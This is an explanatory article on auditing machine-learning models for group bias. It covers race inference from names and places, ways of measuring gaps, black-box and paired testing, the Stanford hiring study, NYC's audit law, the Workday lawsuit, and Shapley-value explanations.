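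Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. A person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.1% of all members of A and 0.3% of all members of B. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A and 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0018, gives a one-third probability that the person belongs to A, down from 60% based on the surname alone, and a two-thirds probability that they belong to B.

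Replacing the second figure with the share of the area's residents who belong to the group would count the group's overall size twice, because the surname table already reflects it.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname and place are unrelated among members of the same group. Relatives with the same surname often live near each other, so this assumption is not quite true. A common extension, BIFSG, adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

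BISG also depends on tables that few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that works from lists of names associated with each group, without a full table of names by race. Even in the United States, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a paper on LinkedIn's members, reports that BISG performs worse for younger people, possibly because its census data are old. An auditor who updates the tables between two versions of a model should recalculate the earlier version's gap with the new tables. Otherwise a change in the race estimates could look like fairness drift.

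### How often the estimates are wrong

BISG classified 85% of Florida voters correctly, according to *STRATA* (2025), but an overall figure like this can hide large differences between groups. Xin and colleagues used BIFSG to assign each North Carolina voter to the most probable group, and 81% of the assignments were correct. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how accuracy varied by voters' self-reported group.

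| Self-reported group | Voters | Classified correctly | Classified as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

Xin and colleagues report a higher accuracy for Black voters, 74%, but this is the share of people classified as Black who are Black. The 65% figure is more relevant to an auditor worried about missing harm to Black customers.

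Random errors in inferred group membership would mostly make the gap between groups look smaller. But the actual errors depend on where people live, which also affects income, credit and prices, so they can make the gap look either larger or smaller than it is.

### Cut-offs and weighting

An auditor can use the probabilities to measure a gap in two ways. The first is to assign each person to any group whose probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%, and leave out people with no probability above it. The second is to count each person partly in every group, in proportion to the group's probability. The person in the example above would count entirely as a member of B under the first method, and as one-third of a member of A and two-thirds of a member of B under the second.

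Examples by Chen and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. A lender serves two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. The auditor knows these proportions and each applicant's address, but not each applicant's group. In the table, the gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points. The top two policies are from Chen and colleagues, and the bottom one swaps the approval rates of A and B.

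| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with 50% cut-off | Gap with weighting | Gaps the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the richer area, nobody in the poorer | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Richer area: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Richer area: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 | −6 to 86 |

Under the middle policy, the lender approves 73 people in the richer area and 27 in the poorer. The cut-off assigns everyone in the richer area to A and everyone in the poorer to B, so its gap of 73 − 27 = 46 points is in effect between neighbourhoods instead of groups. Weighting gives A an approval rate of about 59% (0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27) and B about 41%.

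Weighting misestimates the gap only when the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently. It overstates the gap if the disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours, and understates it if that group does worse, which tends to be the case that would worry an auditor most.

Chen and colleagues estimated applicants' race for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, then compared the results with self-reported race. They used location alone because the public data omit names. Assigning applicants to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a cut-off overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting applicants by those probabilities understated the gaps, because most people lived in areas where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising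 the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is safer, because its smaller error came from opposing biases that happened to offset each other.

An auditor can estimate a group's selection rate by weighting each person's decision by the estimated probability that they belong to the group. Chen and colleagues point out that this is unbiased if the model alone makes the decision and the auditor estimates the probabilities from all the model's inputs, because people with identical inputs receive the same decision whatever their group. The auditor still needs some records with known membership to learn the probabilities, and has to learn them again if retraining adds an input. The method does not work for error rates, because people with the same inputs can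 still have different true outcomes.

### Errors in adjusted comparisons

Regulators often want a comparison that adjusts for legitimate factors such as age, so auditors include inferred race in a regression to estimate the racial gap between otherwise similar people. Xin and colleagues examined this approach using the North Carolina insurance data.

| Monthly premium compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
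|---|---|---|
| Black voters, no adjustment | $2.66 more | $3.42 more |
| Black voters, adjusted for age and sex | $2.55 more | $3.26 more |
| Black voters, also adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 more | $2.27 more |
| Hispanic voters, no adjustment | $3.55 more | $3.32 more |

White voters wrongly classified as Black lower the average premium of the inferred Black group, and this alone would have cut the unadjusted gap to $1.71. The gap grew instead, probably because the method is more likely to recognise Black voters in mostly Black areas, where premiums in these data are higher. The data are especially prone to this second effect because every driver of the same age group and sex in a ZIP code has the same premium.

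A study by Greenwald and colleagues, cited in *STRATA*, found that errors in inferred race biased the measured approval gap in small-business lending by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues cite the same study as a case in which inferred race made the gap look too small.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) concludes that random variation in BISG's estimates is usually negligible and that bias is the real problem, so a confidence interval that reflects only random variation offers little protection against error. BIRDiE, a method by McCartan and colleagues, tries to remove the bias by using surnames as an additional source of evidence. It works if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded respects. That assumption would fail if, for example, a loan officer reacted to the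 name itself.

### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues proved that an auditor who has to infer group membership usually cannot determine the true gap between groups, however many records the auditor has. They recommend reporting every value of the gap that fits the data.

The last column of the lending table shows such ranges. Under the middle policy, the auditor sees 73 approvals in the richer area, where 70 applicants belong to A and 30 to B, so A received between 43 and 70 of them. In the poorer area, A could have received anywhere from none to all of the 27 approvals. Overall, A received between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals and B received the rest, so the gap lies between −14 and 94 points, and the auditor cannot tell which group did better.

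The range shrinks when the available information predicts either membership or the decision very well. Under the top policy, the address determines the decision, so only a 40-point gap is consistent with the data. In the researchers' tests, location and income gave wide ranges for mortgage approvals, while genetic information about race gave narrow ones for doses of the blood thinner warfarin. A wide range is still useful if it excludes zero, because the auditor then knows that a gap exists without relying on untestable assumptions.

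### Protecting groups without naming them

An auditor can also search a model's errors for clusters of similar people whom the model serves badly. A cluster of recordings that a speech recogniser gets wrong might turn out to come from speakers with one accent. This method needs no group data, but it needs the true outcomes, and some clusters will look bad by chance. If the model serves 1,000 clusters equally well and an auditor tests each at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will be flagged wrongly. The search can also miss a group whose members are spread thinly across many clusters.

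Distributionally robust optimisation applies a similar idea during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is, so a small group has little influence on the result. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) instead minimise the highest average loss that any permitted reweighting of the records could produce. In practice, this gives more weight to records with high losses.

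The developer has to guess the smallest group's share of the population, α, which determines how far the weights may move. If w is a record's new weight relative to its ordinary weight, the average of (w − 1)² may not exceed (1/α − 1)². For a group that makes up 20% of the population, the limit is 16, which allows a weighting that counts only that group's members, whoever they are. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the group's loss, so reducing it limits how badly the model can serve the group. In an experiment with a text autocomplete system, the method raised the average satisfaction of minority users.

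This guarantee is weak when losses vary widely within groups. Suppose a model makes 30 errors among 100 members of a minority and 90 among 900 other people. The method has no group labels, so it gives extra weight to all 120 errors, three-quarters of which are outside the minority. If some of these apparent errors are actually mistakes in the records, training will push the model to reproduce those mistakes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes the related criticism that data corruption unrelated to demographic groups can determine the worst case, which is then a poor measure of fairness between groups.

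Neither approach measures a gap between named groups, so an organisation that has to show how it treats women or Black applicants still needs group data.

### What EU law allows

European Union data-protection law generally bars organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contained an exception that let providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. Since 27 July 2026, the exception has also covered deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other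 AI systems and models. A city that buys a tool for scoring permit applications can now rely on the exception to test the tool for ethnic bias.

The organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
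- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it had to process the data and why other data would not do.

In January 2026, EU data-protection authorities urged lawmakers to keep the strict necessity test, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the test for everyone it covers.

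The exception already applies, but providers of high-risk systems do not have to look for and correct bias in their data until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 4a itself does not require deployers, or providers of other systems, to test for bias.

The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out using this exception to send ethnic data to a third party for matching, even though that arrangement can protect privacy. The deletion rule is hard to apply to models that keep learning. Article 4a expressly mentions bias in systems whose outputs influence later inputs, but it leaves unclear whether an organisation that has corrected one version may keep the data to test the next. If not, the organisation will have to collect the data again after retraining.

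## Auditing a model whose workings are hidden

An auditor may know which group each person belongs to but be unable to look inside the model. A vendor may refuse to disclose how its product works, and an employer that buys scores may know no more than an outsider. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees a system's inputs and outputs but not its code, parameters or training data. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, defines AI audits in general this way. In *Opening AI's black box*, an interview with Scheffler (2026), Metaxa describes probing a system methodically, measuring its outputs and inferring from them how it works and what effects it has.

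### Planning the audit

A black-box audit describes a model at one point in time, so the auditor should settle what is under test before collecting any evidence.

1. Choose the decision. A hiring tool may produce a score, then a recommendation, and a recruiter may then send an invitation. The gap between groups can differ at each step.
2. Choose the population and the dates. If older applicants tend to give up halfway through an online test, an audit of completed tests will miss them.
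3. Choose the measure, the groups and the smallest gap that matters. An auditor who leaves this until last can report only the measures on which the model looks good.
4. Record the model version and its cut-off. If the model learns online, the owner can save a copy at a set time for the auditor to test.
5. Collect the evidence, and keep the test inputs so that the owner can repeat the test on the next version.

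### What each level of access allows

The evidence an auditor can collect depends on what the owner, a court or a regulator makes available.

| What the auditor has | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on real people, with their groups | Selection rates and the gap between them | Whether the decisions were right, and why the rates differ |
| The model's answers to made-up inputs | Whether changing one detail changes the answer | How large the gap is among real people |
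| Real people's inputs, decisions and later outcomes | Error rates, calibration, and gaps between people with similar records | Whether a different model could do the job with a smaller gap |
| Code, parameters and training data as well | What the model learned from, and how alternatives would perform | How staff act on the output |

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-care tool because they had patients' later health records as well as the scores. Code without patient data would have been less useful, because the gap between groups depends on whom the model scores.

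Only the last level lets an auditor train other models to look for a less discriminatory alternative, which can decide a US disparate-impact case. An owner that cannot share its data can run an outsider's tests itself, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model.

Research on hiring shows how much an audit's findings depend on the auditor's access. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) point out that a study inside one company cannot show whether the people it rejects are also rejected elsewhere, and that a test of a model outside real use cannot show what happened to actual applicants.

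### Paired tests

An auditor who can submit inputs but has no records of real decisions can run a paired test. The auditor prepares two inputs that are identical except for one signal of group membership, such as the name on a CV, and compares the results. Researchers can also pair advertisements to see whom a platform shows each one to.

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs to a screening model, each pair with one man's name and one woman's. The model treats both CVs alike in 945 pairs, recommends only the man's in 40 and only the woman's in 15. It therefore recommends 25 more men's CVs than women's, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. If names made no difference on average, the 55 unequal pairs would split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this lopsided only about once in a thousand audits.

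Economists have long used the method to test employers, and call it a "correspondence study". In the largest one, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the study found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. A correspondence study cannot show whether a recruiter or an algorithm rejected an applicant.

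A model can pass a paired test and still have a disparate impact. If it ignores names but penalises career breaks, it will treat both CVs in every pair alike but still reject more women, because real women's CVs contain more breaks. A failed test doesn't show how large the problem is. If a name matters only for borderline candidates, the measured effect will be large when the auditor writes borderline CVs and small when they write excellent ones. A name can also suggest age or social class, so the auditor may not know which signal the model picked up.

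Auditors cannot test every system by swapping the name on an application. A tool that scores how people play a computer game has no name field, and nobody knows in advance which movements the model would associate with Black or female players. If a model learns online, the first CV of a pair can change it before the second arrives. The auditor can randomise the order of the CVs or test a saved copy of the model.

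### How many decisions an audit needs

To measure the gap among real people, the auditor has to collect enough decisions from each group. The number depends on the selection rates, p₁ and p₂, and on how much risk of error the auditor accepts. The usual choices are a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. These correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of people per group:

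n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁−p₂)²

For selection rates of 20% and 25%, this gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the people the model scores, the auditor has to wait for about 21,800 decisions to find 1,090 of its members.

By then the auditor would also have about 20,700 decisions on the larger group. Using all of them, instead of a matching 1,090, makes that group's rate very precise and cuts the total needed to roughly 12,000. Collecting that many at 2,000 a month still takes six months, and a model retrained every quarter would change at least once in that time. The model's owner can avoid the wait by running the current version on stored applications.

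Small gaps require far larger samples to detect. Detecting a difference between 20% and 22.5% takes about 4,190 people per group, nearly four times as many. A paired test needs fewer because the two CVs in a pair differ only in the trait being tested. For a split like the one above, with 4% of pairs favouring the man and 1.5% favouring the woman, about 690 pairs give the same power.

### Choosing which records to submit

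An auditor with query access may need fewer samples if it chooses its queries carefully. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe two existing approaches. One is to query the model until the auditor can build a copy, then measure the gap between groups on the copy, but this gives the auditor a working replica of the owner's product. The other is to compare the groups' averages over a large sample, which takes many queries and doesn't indicate where the gap comes from.

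Ajarra and Basu's own method, ALeBi, learns only how the model's answers compare between groups. The auditor starts with records from the population the model serves, knowing each record's group but not the model's decision on it. ALeBi builds on a form of machine learning in which a program requests answers only for cases where the explanations that fit the answers so far predict different results. Ajarra and Basu apply this idea to sets of records drawn from different groups instead of to single records. The method estimates the largest selection-rate gap between any two groups and identifies the kinds of people among whom the gap is widest.

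The saving depends on a quantity they call the inter-group star number, s, which measures how many separate comparisons an auditor might have to check one by one. If an audit without selective querying needs n queries, one of their upper bounds is, up to a constant factor, about

1.72 × s × ln(2.72 × n ÷ s)

With n at 10,000 and s at 100, this comes to about 960. If s is as large as n, the method saves nothing. An auditor who cannot see inside a model can work out s only by assuming what family of models it belongs to, so the saving is hard to guarantee. The method measures gaps in selection rates, not in errors, and all the answers must come from a single, unchanging version of the model. A firm that recognises an audit may tailor its answers to it, so records of ordinary decisions are stronger evidence than replies to test queries.

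### How pooling hides bias

Auditors short of data are tempted to combine several jobs. This can reverse the result, as in the following invented figures.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 400 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 500 (18%) | 147 of 500 (29.4%) | 1.63 |

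Group B does worse in each job, and both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. Yet B does better in the pooled figures, because most of its members applied for job 1, where the model selects a far larger share of applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An owner who relied on the pooled row would conclude that group A needed help and might adjust the model in the wrong direction.

Looking at each job separately has a cost, because the samples are smaller. A common test of statistical significance divides the difference in rates by its standard error:

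z = (difference in rates) ÷ √[r(1−r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. Job 1 gives 0.15 ÷ 0.054, or about 2.8. Job 2 gives 0.03 ÷ 0.033, or about 0.9, so chance could easily explain its gap, even though the ratio is the same.

The auditor can safely combine the jobs by first comparing the groups within each job. If the model had selected both groups at the same rate in each job, it would have selected 152 members of B for job 1 and 9.4 for job 2. It selected 140 and 7, a total of 14.4 fewer, and chance would typically shift that total by only about 5. The auditor should still report each job separately, because a shortfall in one can cancel an excess in another.

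### The Stanford hiring study

In June 2026, Stanford University (2026) publicised a study by Bommasani and colleagues, one of the first large studies of hiring algorithms in actual use. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The agreement with pymetrics did not let the company edit or veto the research.

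For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. A score of 0.5 or more counts as "recommend", although some clients see three or five categories instead of two. The researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, since a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not have read them all.

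They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact, uncorrected | With adverse impact, corrected |
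|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule on the pooled figures, which matches pymetrics' earlier published results. The separate tests show adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten positions. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. For Asian applicants, the figures were 14.7% and 18.5%. Recommending both groups at the same rate as the most recommended group in the affected positions would have added 11,513 recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants.

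In the paper, 26% and 15% are shares of applications. News reports often give them as shares of applicants, and the same error appears in the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

The cause is unknown. The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before using it. Outside researchers funded by the company had checked seven models and confirmed that training included a constraint on these differences. The people who later applied may have differed from those on whom pymetrics had tested the models, but the Stanford team could not see how the company developed the models.

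The study also does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not judge whether the models served a business need or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect this gap to make their totals too low, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who disclosed their race differ from those who didn't.

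Because the data covered many employers, the team could also look for people who were rejected everywhere they applied. Among applicants to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and among applicants to ten, 4% received none. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent. The researchers then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, an experiment nobody could perform on human recruiters. All 939 people with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. If applicants had applied more widely, but still to related positions, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

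The team attributes the excess to employers' shared reliance on one vendor, partly because rejections in the study by Kline, Rose and Walters looked independent. That comparison is weaker than it seems because the study used made-up applicants designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers deciding separately would tend to reject the same weak candidates.

### New York City's annual audit

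New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of hiring tools. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if it has undergone a bias audit within one year of its use, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. None of these conditions requires a particular result from the tool. If a vendor retrains its model every quarter, an employer can comply with an audit of a version that is three updates old.

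The law's guidance could also lead auditors to make the pooling error. It describes a vendor giving an independent auditor historical data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues say the city's sample calculation appears to merge all of the data, and they recommend a separate calculation for each position. A vendor with results like those of pymetrics could publish reassuring ratios while fully complying with the law.

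In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city department that enforces the law had found one. Because these are possible violations in a small group of companies, they are better evidence of how well the department checks for violations than of how many employers break the law.

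The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Employers have much discretion in deciding whether the law covers them, and applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

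### Mobley v. Workday

Sarah Bana, a co-author of the Stanford study, said that the employer bears the legal exposure, not the vendor (Dunham, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). A lawsuit in California is testing whether a vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed his claims of intentional bias but let the disparate-impact claims continue (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

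In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim against Workday together. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period.

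The order also considers whether Workday runs one system or many, which matters to auditors. Mobley alleges that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector learns from each customer, and that if an employer disfavours members of a protected class, the tool recommends fewer of them to that employer. Workday replied, without offering evidence, that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. It also argued that any disparate impact would depend on who already works for each employer, so the applicants had no common claim.

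Lin answered that in nearly every large disparate-impact case, the effect is stronger in some parts of an organisation than in others, where it may be absent. Plaintiffs can still use statistics to prove the net effect of a single policy, and Workday can later present evidence that its AI does not operate in a unified way. Lin's answer settles for now who may sue together, but not how to measure the effect. If the tool learns separately for each employer, a figure for all employers combined could mislead as badly as the pooled row in the table above. An auditor would need separate results for each employer and position, updated as the tool learned more.

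Those data have proved hard to get. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs could not get employers' applicant data from Workday either, whose contracts say that customers own their data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Yet some of the companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The judge did order Workday to produce official workforce records on its own staff, because it uses the same AI tools in its hiring.

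On 22 June, Lin ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss parts of the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that the claims under California's employment-discrimination law survived because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A disability claim alleging that the tools treat signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness also survived. Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them, not because of the evidence.

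In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the collective action was still provisional then and the exchange of evidence was continuing. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

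## Using explanations to trace the cause of a disparity

The Stanford team found which positions had adverse impact but not why. An auditor who can rerun a model on real people's records with different inputs can investigate which inputs produce a gap.

### Splitting a gap between the inputs

The usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. Applied to a model, it divides the difference between one person's score and the average score among the model's inputs.

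Suppose an employer's screening model uses two inputs, a test result and the number of years worked without a break. The average score is 50, and one applicant scores 70. To find the score from the test result alone, the auditor keeps the applicant's test result, replaces the years worked with values from many other applicants, and averages the model's scores. This gives 60. Keeping only the years worked gives 54. How much each input adds to the score depends on which one is counted first.

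| Order | Test result adds | Work record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Test result first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Work record first | 70 − 54 = 16 | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 | 7 |

The two Shapley values add up to 20, the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average. For a model with p inputs, the value for input j is

φⱼ = sum over T of [|T|! × (p − |T| − 1)! ÷ p!] × [v(T and j) − v(T)]

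T is each possible set of inputs other than j, |T| is the number of inputs in it, and v(T) is the average score when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in T come before j. A model with 20 inputs has about a million possible sets, so software such as SHAP usually uses shortcuts or approximations.

To explain a gap between groups, the auditor averages each input's Shapley values within each group. In this invented example, half the applicants are men and half are women.

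| | Men | Women | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Work record | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| Average score | 54 | 46 | 8 |

The work record puts women 10 points behind, and the test result narrows that gap by 2 points. The same calculation works for other measures. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) presents Shapley values that sum to the gap in selection rates, and later researchers did the same for true positive rates.

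*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) points out that the figures for each group also help in choosing a remedy. If an input raises the acceptance rates of both men and women, but men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If it raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence helps women.

### How a proxy can look harmless

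Shapley values become harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose the employer's data also include years of pension contributions, which always equal the years worked without a break, and the model uses only the years worked. The auditor can fill in an unknown input in two ways. The interventional method draws values from all applicants and attributes the whole effect to years worked. The observational method draws values only from applicants who match on the known inputs, and splits the effect equally between the two columns, even though the model doesn't use pension contributions.

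Retraining can make this worse. If the next version uses pension contributions instead of the work record, every score may stay the same, but the interventional method will give the work record no credit. An auditor tracking only the record's credit would conclude that the problem had gone away. Credit can also be spread so thinly that no input looks important, as when ten related inputs each account for one point of a ten-point gap.

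Checking how much credit the protected attribute itself gets is no safer. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) constructs a model that receives group membership but gives it no weight. Its score depends on one other input, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. People with −2 or 2 belong to one group and people with −1 or 1 to the other. The average score is zero in both groups, and group membership gets no credit under either method. Yet if the score equals the input, a cut-off of 1.5 selects half of the first group and nobody from the second.

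Opposite effects can also cancel out. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the overall outcomes look equal. To find such cases, Mougan, State and colleagues train a second model, an "inspector", to predict people's group from their Shapley values alone. If the inspector's AUC is clearly above 0.5, the original model uses its inputs differently for the two groups. The researchers prove that if the Shapley values are unrelated to group membership, the scores are too, but the scores can be unrelated to group membership even when the Shapley values are not.

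In tests on US census data, inspectors distinguished people recorded as White from those recorded as "Other" with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.79, depending on what the model predicted. The interventional and observational methods gave almost identical results. In further tests on a model that predicts income, education contributed strongly to the differences between racial groups, and weekly working hours contributed less.

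Unlike the tests of inputs described earlier, an inspector is not affected by a proxy that the model does not use. But it does not show whether using an input is justified. Any model that relies on experience will fail this test if one group has more experience, even if experience is essential to the job.

### Counterfactuals, readable models and logical explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a decision. For example, a rejected applicant might have passed with two more years of unbroken employment. Such explanations are useful to applicants, and auditors can use them to check whether rejected women typically need a larger change than rejected men. But several changes may each be enough to reverse a decision, and some may be impossible in practice.

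Another option is a model that people can read directly. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input, and sometimes a small table for a pair of inputs, and adds the values to produce a score. An auditor can read how much a two-year career break lowers the score from the curve for career breaks, without having to estimate it. But the curve doesn't show who takes career breaks, so the auditor still has to check for proxies. The model Amsterdam chose for its welfare checks was readable but still biased.

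Logical explanations are meant to show why a particular decision had to come out as it did. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the person's other characteristics. Their program starts with all the facts and removes them one at a time, putting a fact back if leaving it out would allow a different decision.

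The researchers tried this on a simplified German credit dataset with ten yes-or-no inputs. The model rated a male applicant, Yahya, a good risk, and the explanation consisted of his age, his savings, the loan duration, being single and wanting to buy a car. Sex was not included. But they also gave the program, as background knowledge, a rule found in the data that no female applicant was both single and buying a car. The explanation could therefore apply only to men, so being single and buying a car were together a proxy for sex.

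This example also shows a weakness in tests that change only the protected attribute. Changing Yahya's sex creates a single woman buying a car, a kind of applicant that does not occur in the data. Sonna and Grastien prove that when such a proxy exists, two models can treat every real applicant identically while this kind of test finds bias in only one of them.

The use of a proxy doesn't settle whether the decision was unfair. The researchers found that the model also gave a good rating to women who were not single and had the same age, savings and loan duration as Yahya, and they concluded that his treatment was fair. That conclusion depends on a human judgement that these women are equivalent to him. The background rule is also fragile, because single women do buy cars and one such applicant in the next batch of data would break it.

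### Monitoring by explanation shift

Lenders may wait years to learn which borrowers default, so they cannot check a model's error rates straight away. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a check that needs no outcomes. The auditor calculates Shapley values for older records that were not used in training and for new ones, then trains a classifier to tell old from new using only those values. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier detected no change in how the model uses its inputs. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's weights indicate which inputs are responsible.

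The first experiments tested the idea on artificial data with 50,000 records in each set. In one, two previously unrelated inputs became slightly correlated, while the distribution of each stayed the same. Statistical tests of each input detected no change, but the Shapley values changed unmistakably. In another, the values of an input that had no bearing on the outcome shifted. A statistical test of that input detected the shift, while the Shapley values correctly stayed the same. In a third, two inputs swapped ranges, which changed the Shapley values but not the distribution of predictions.

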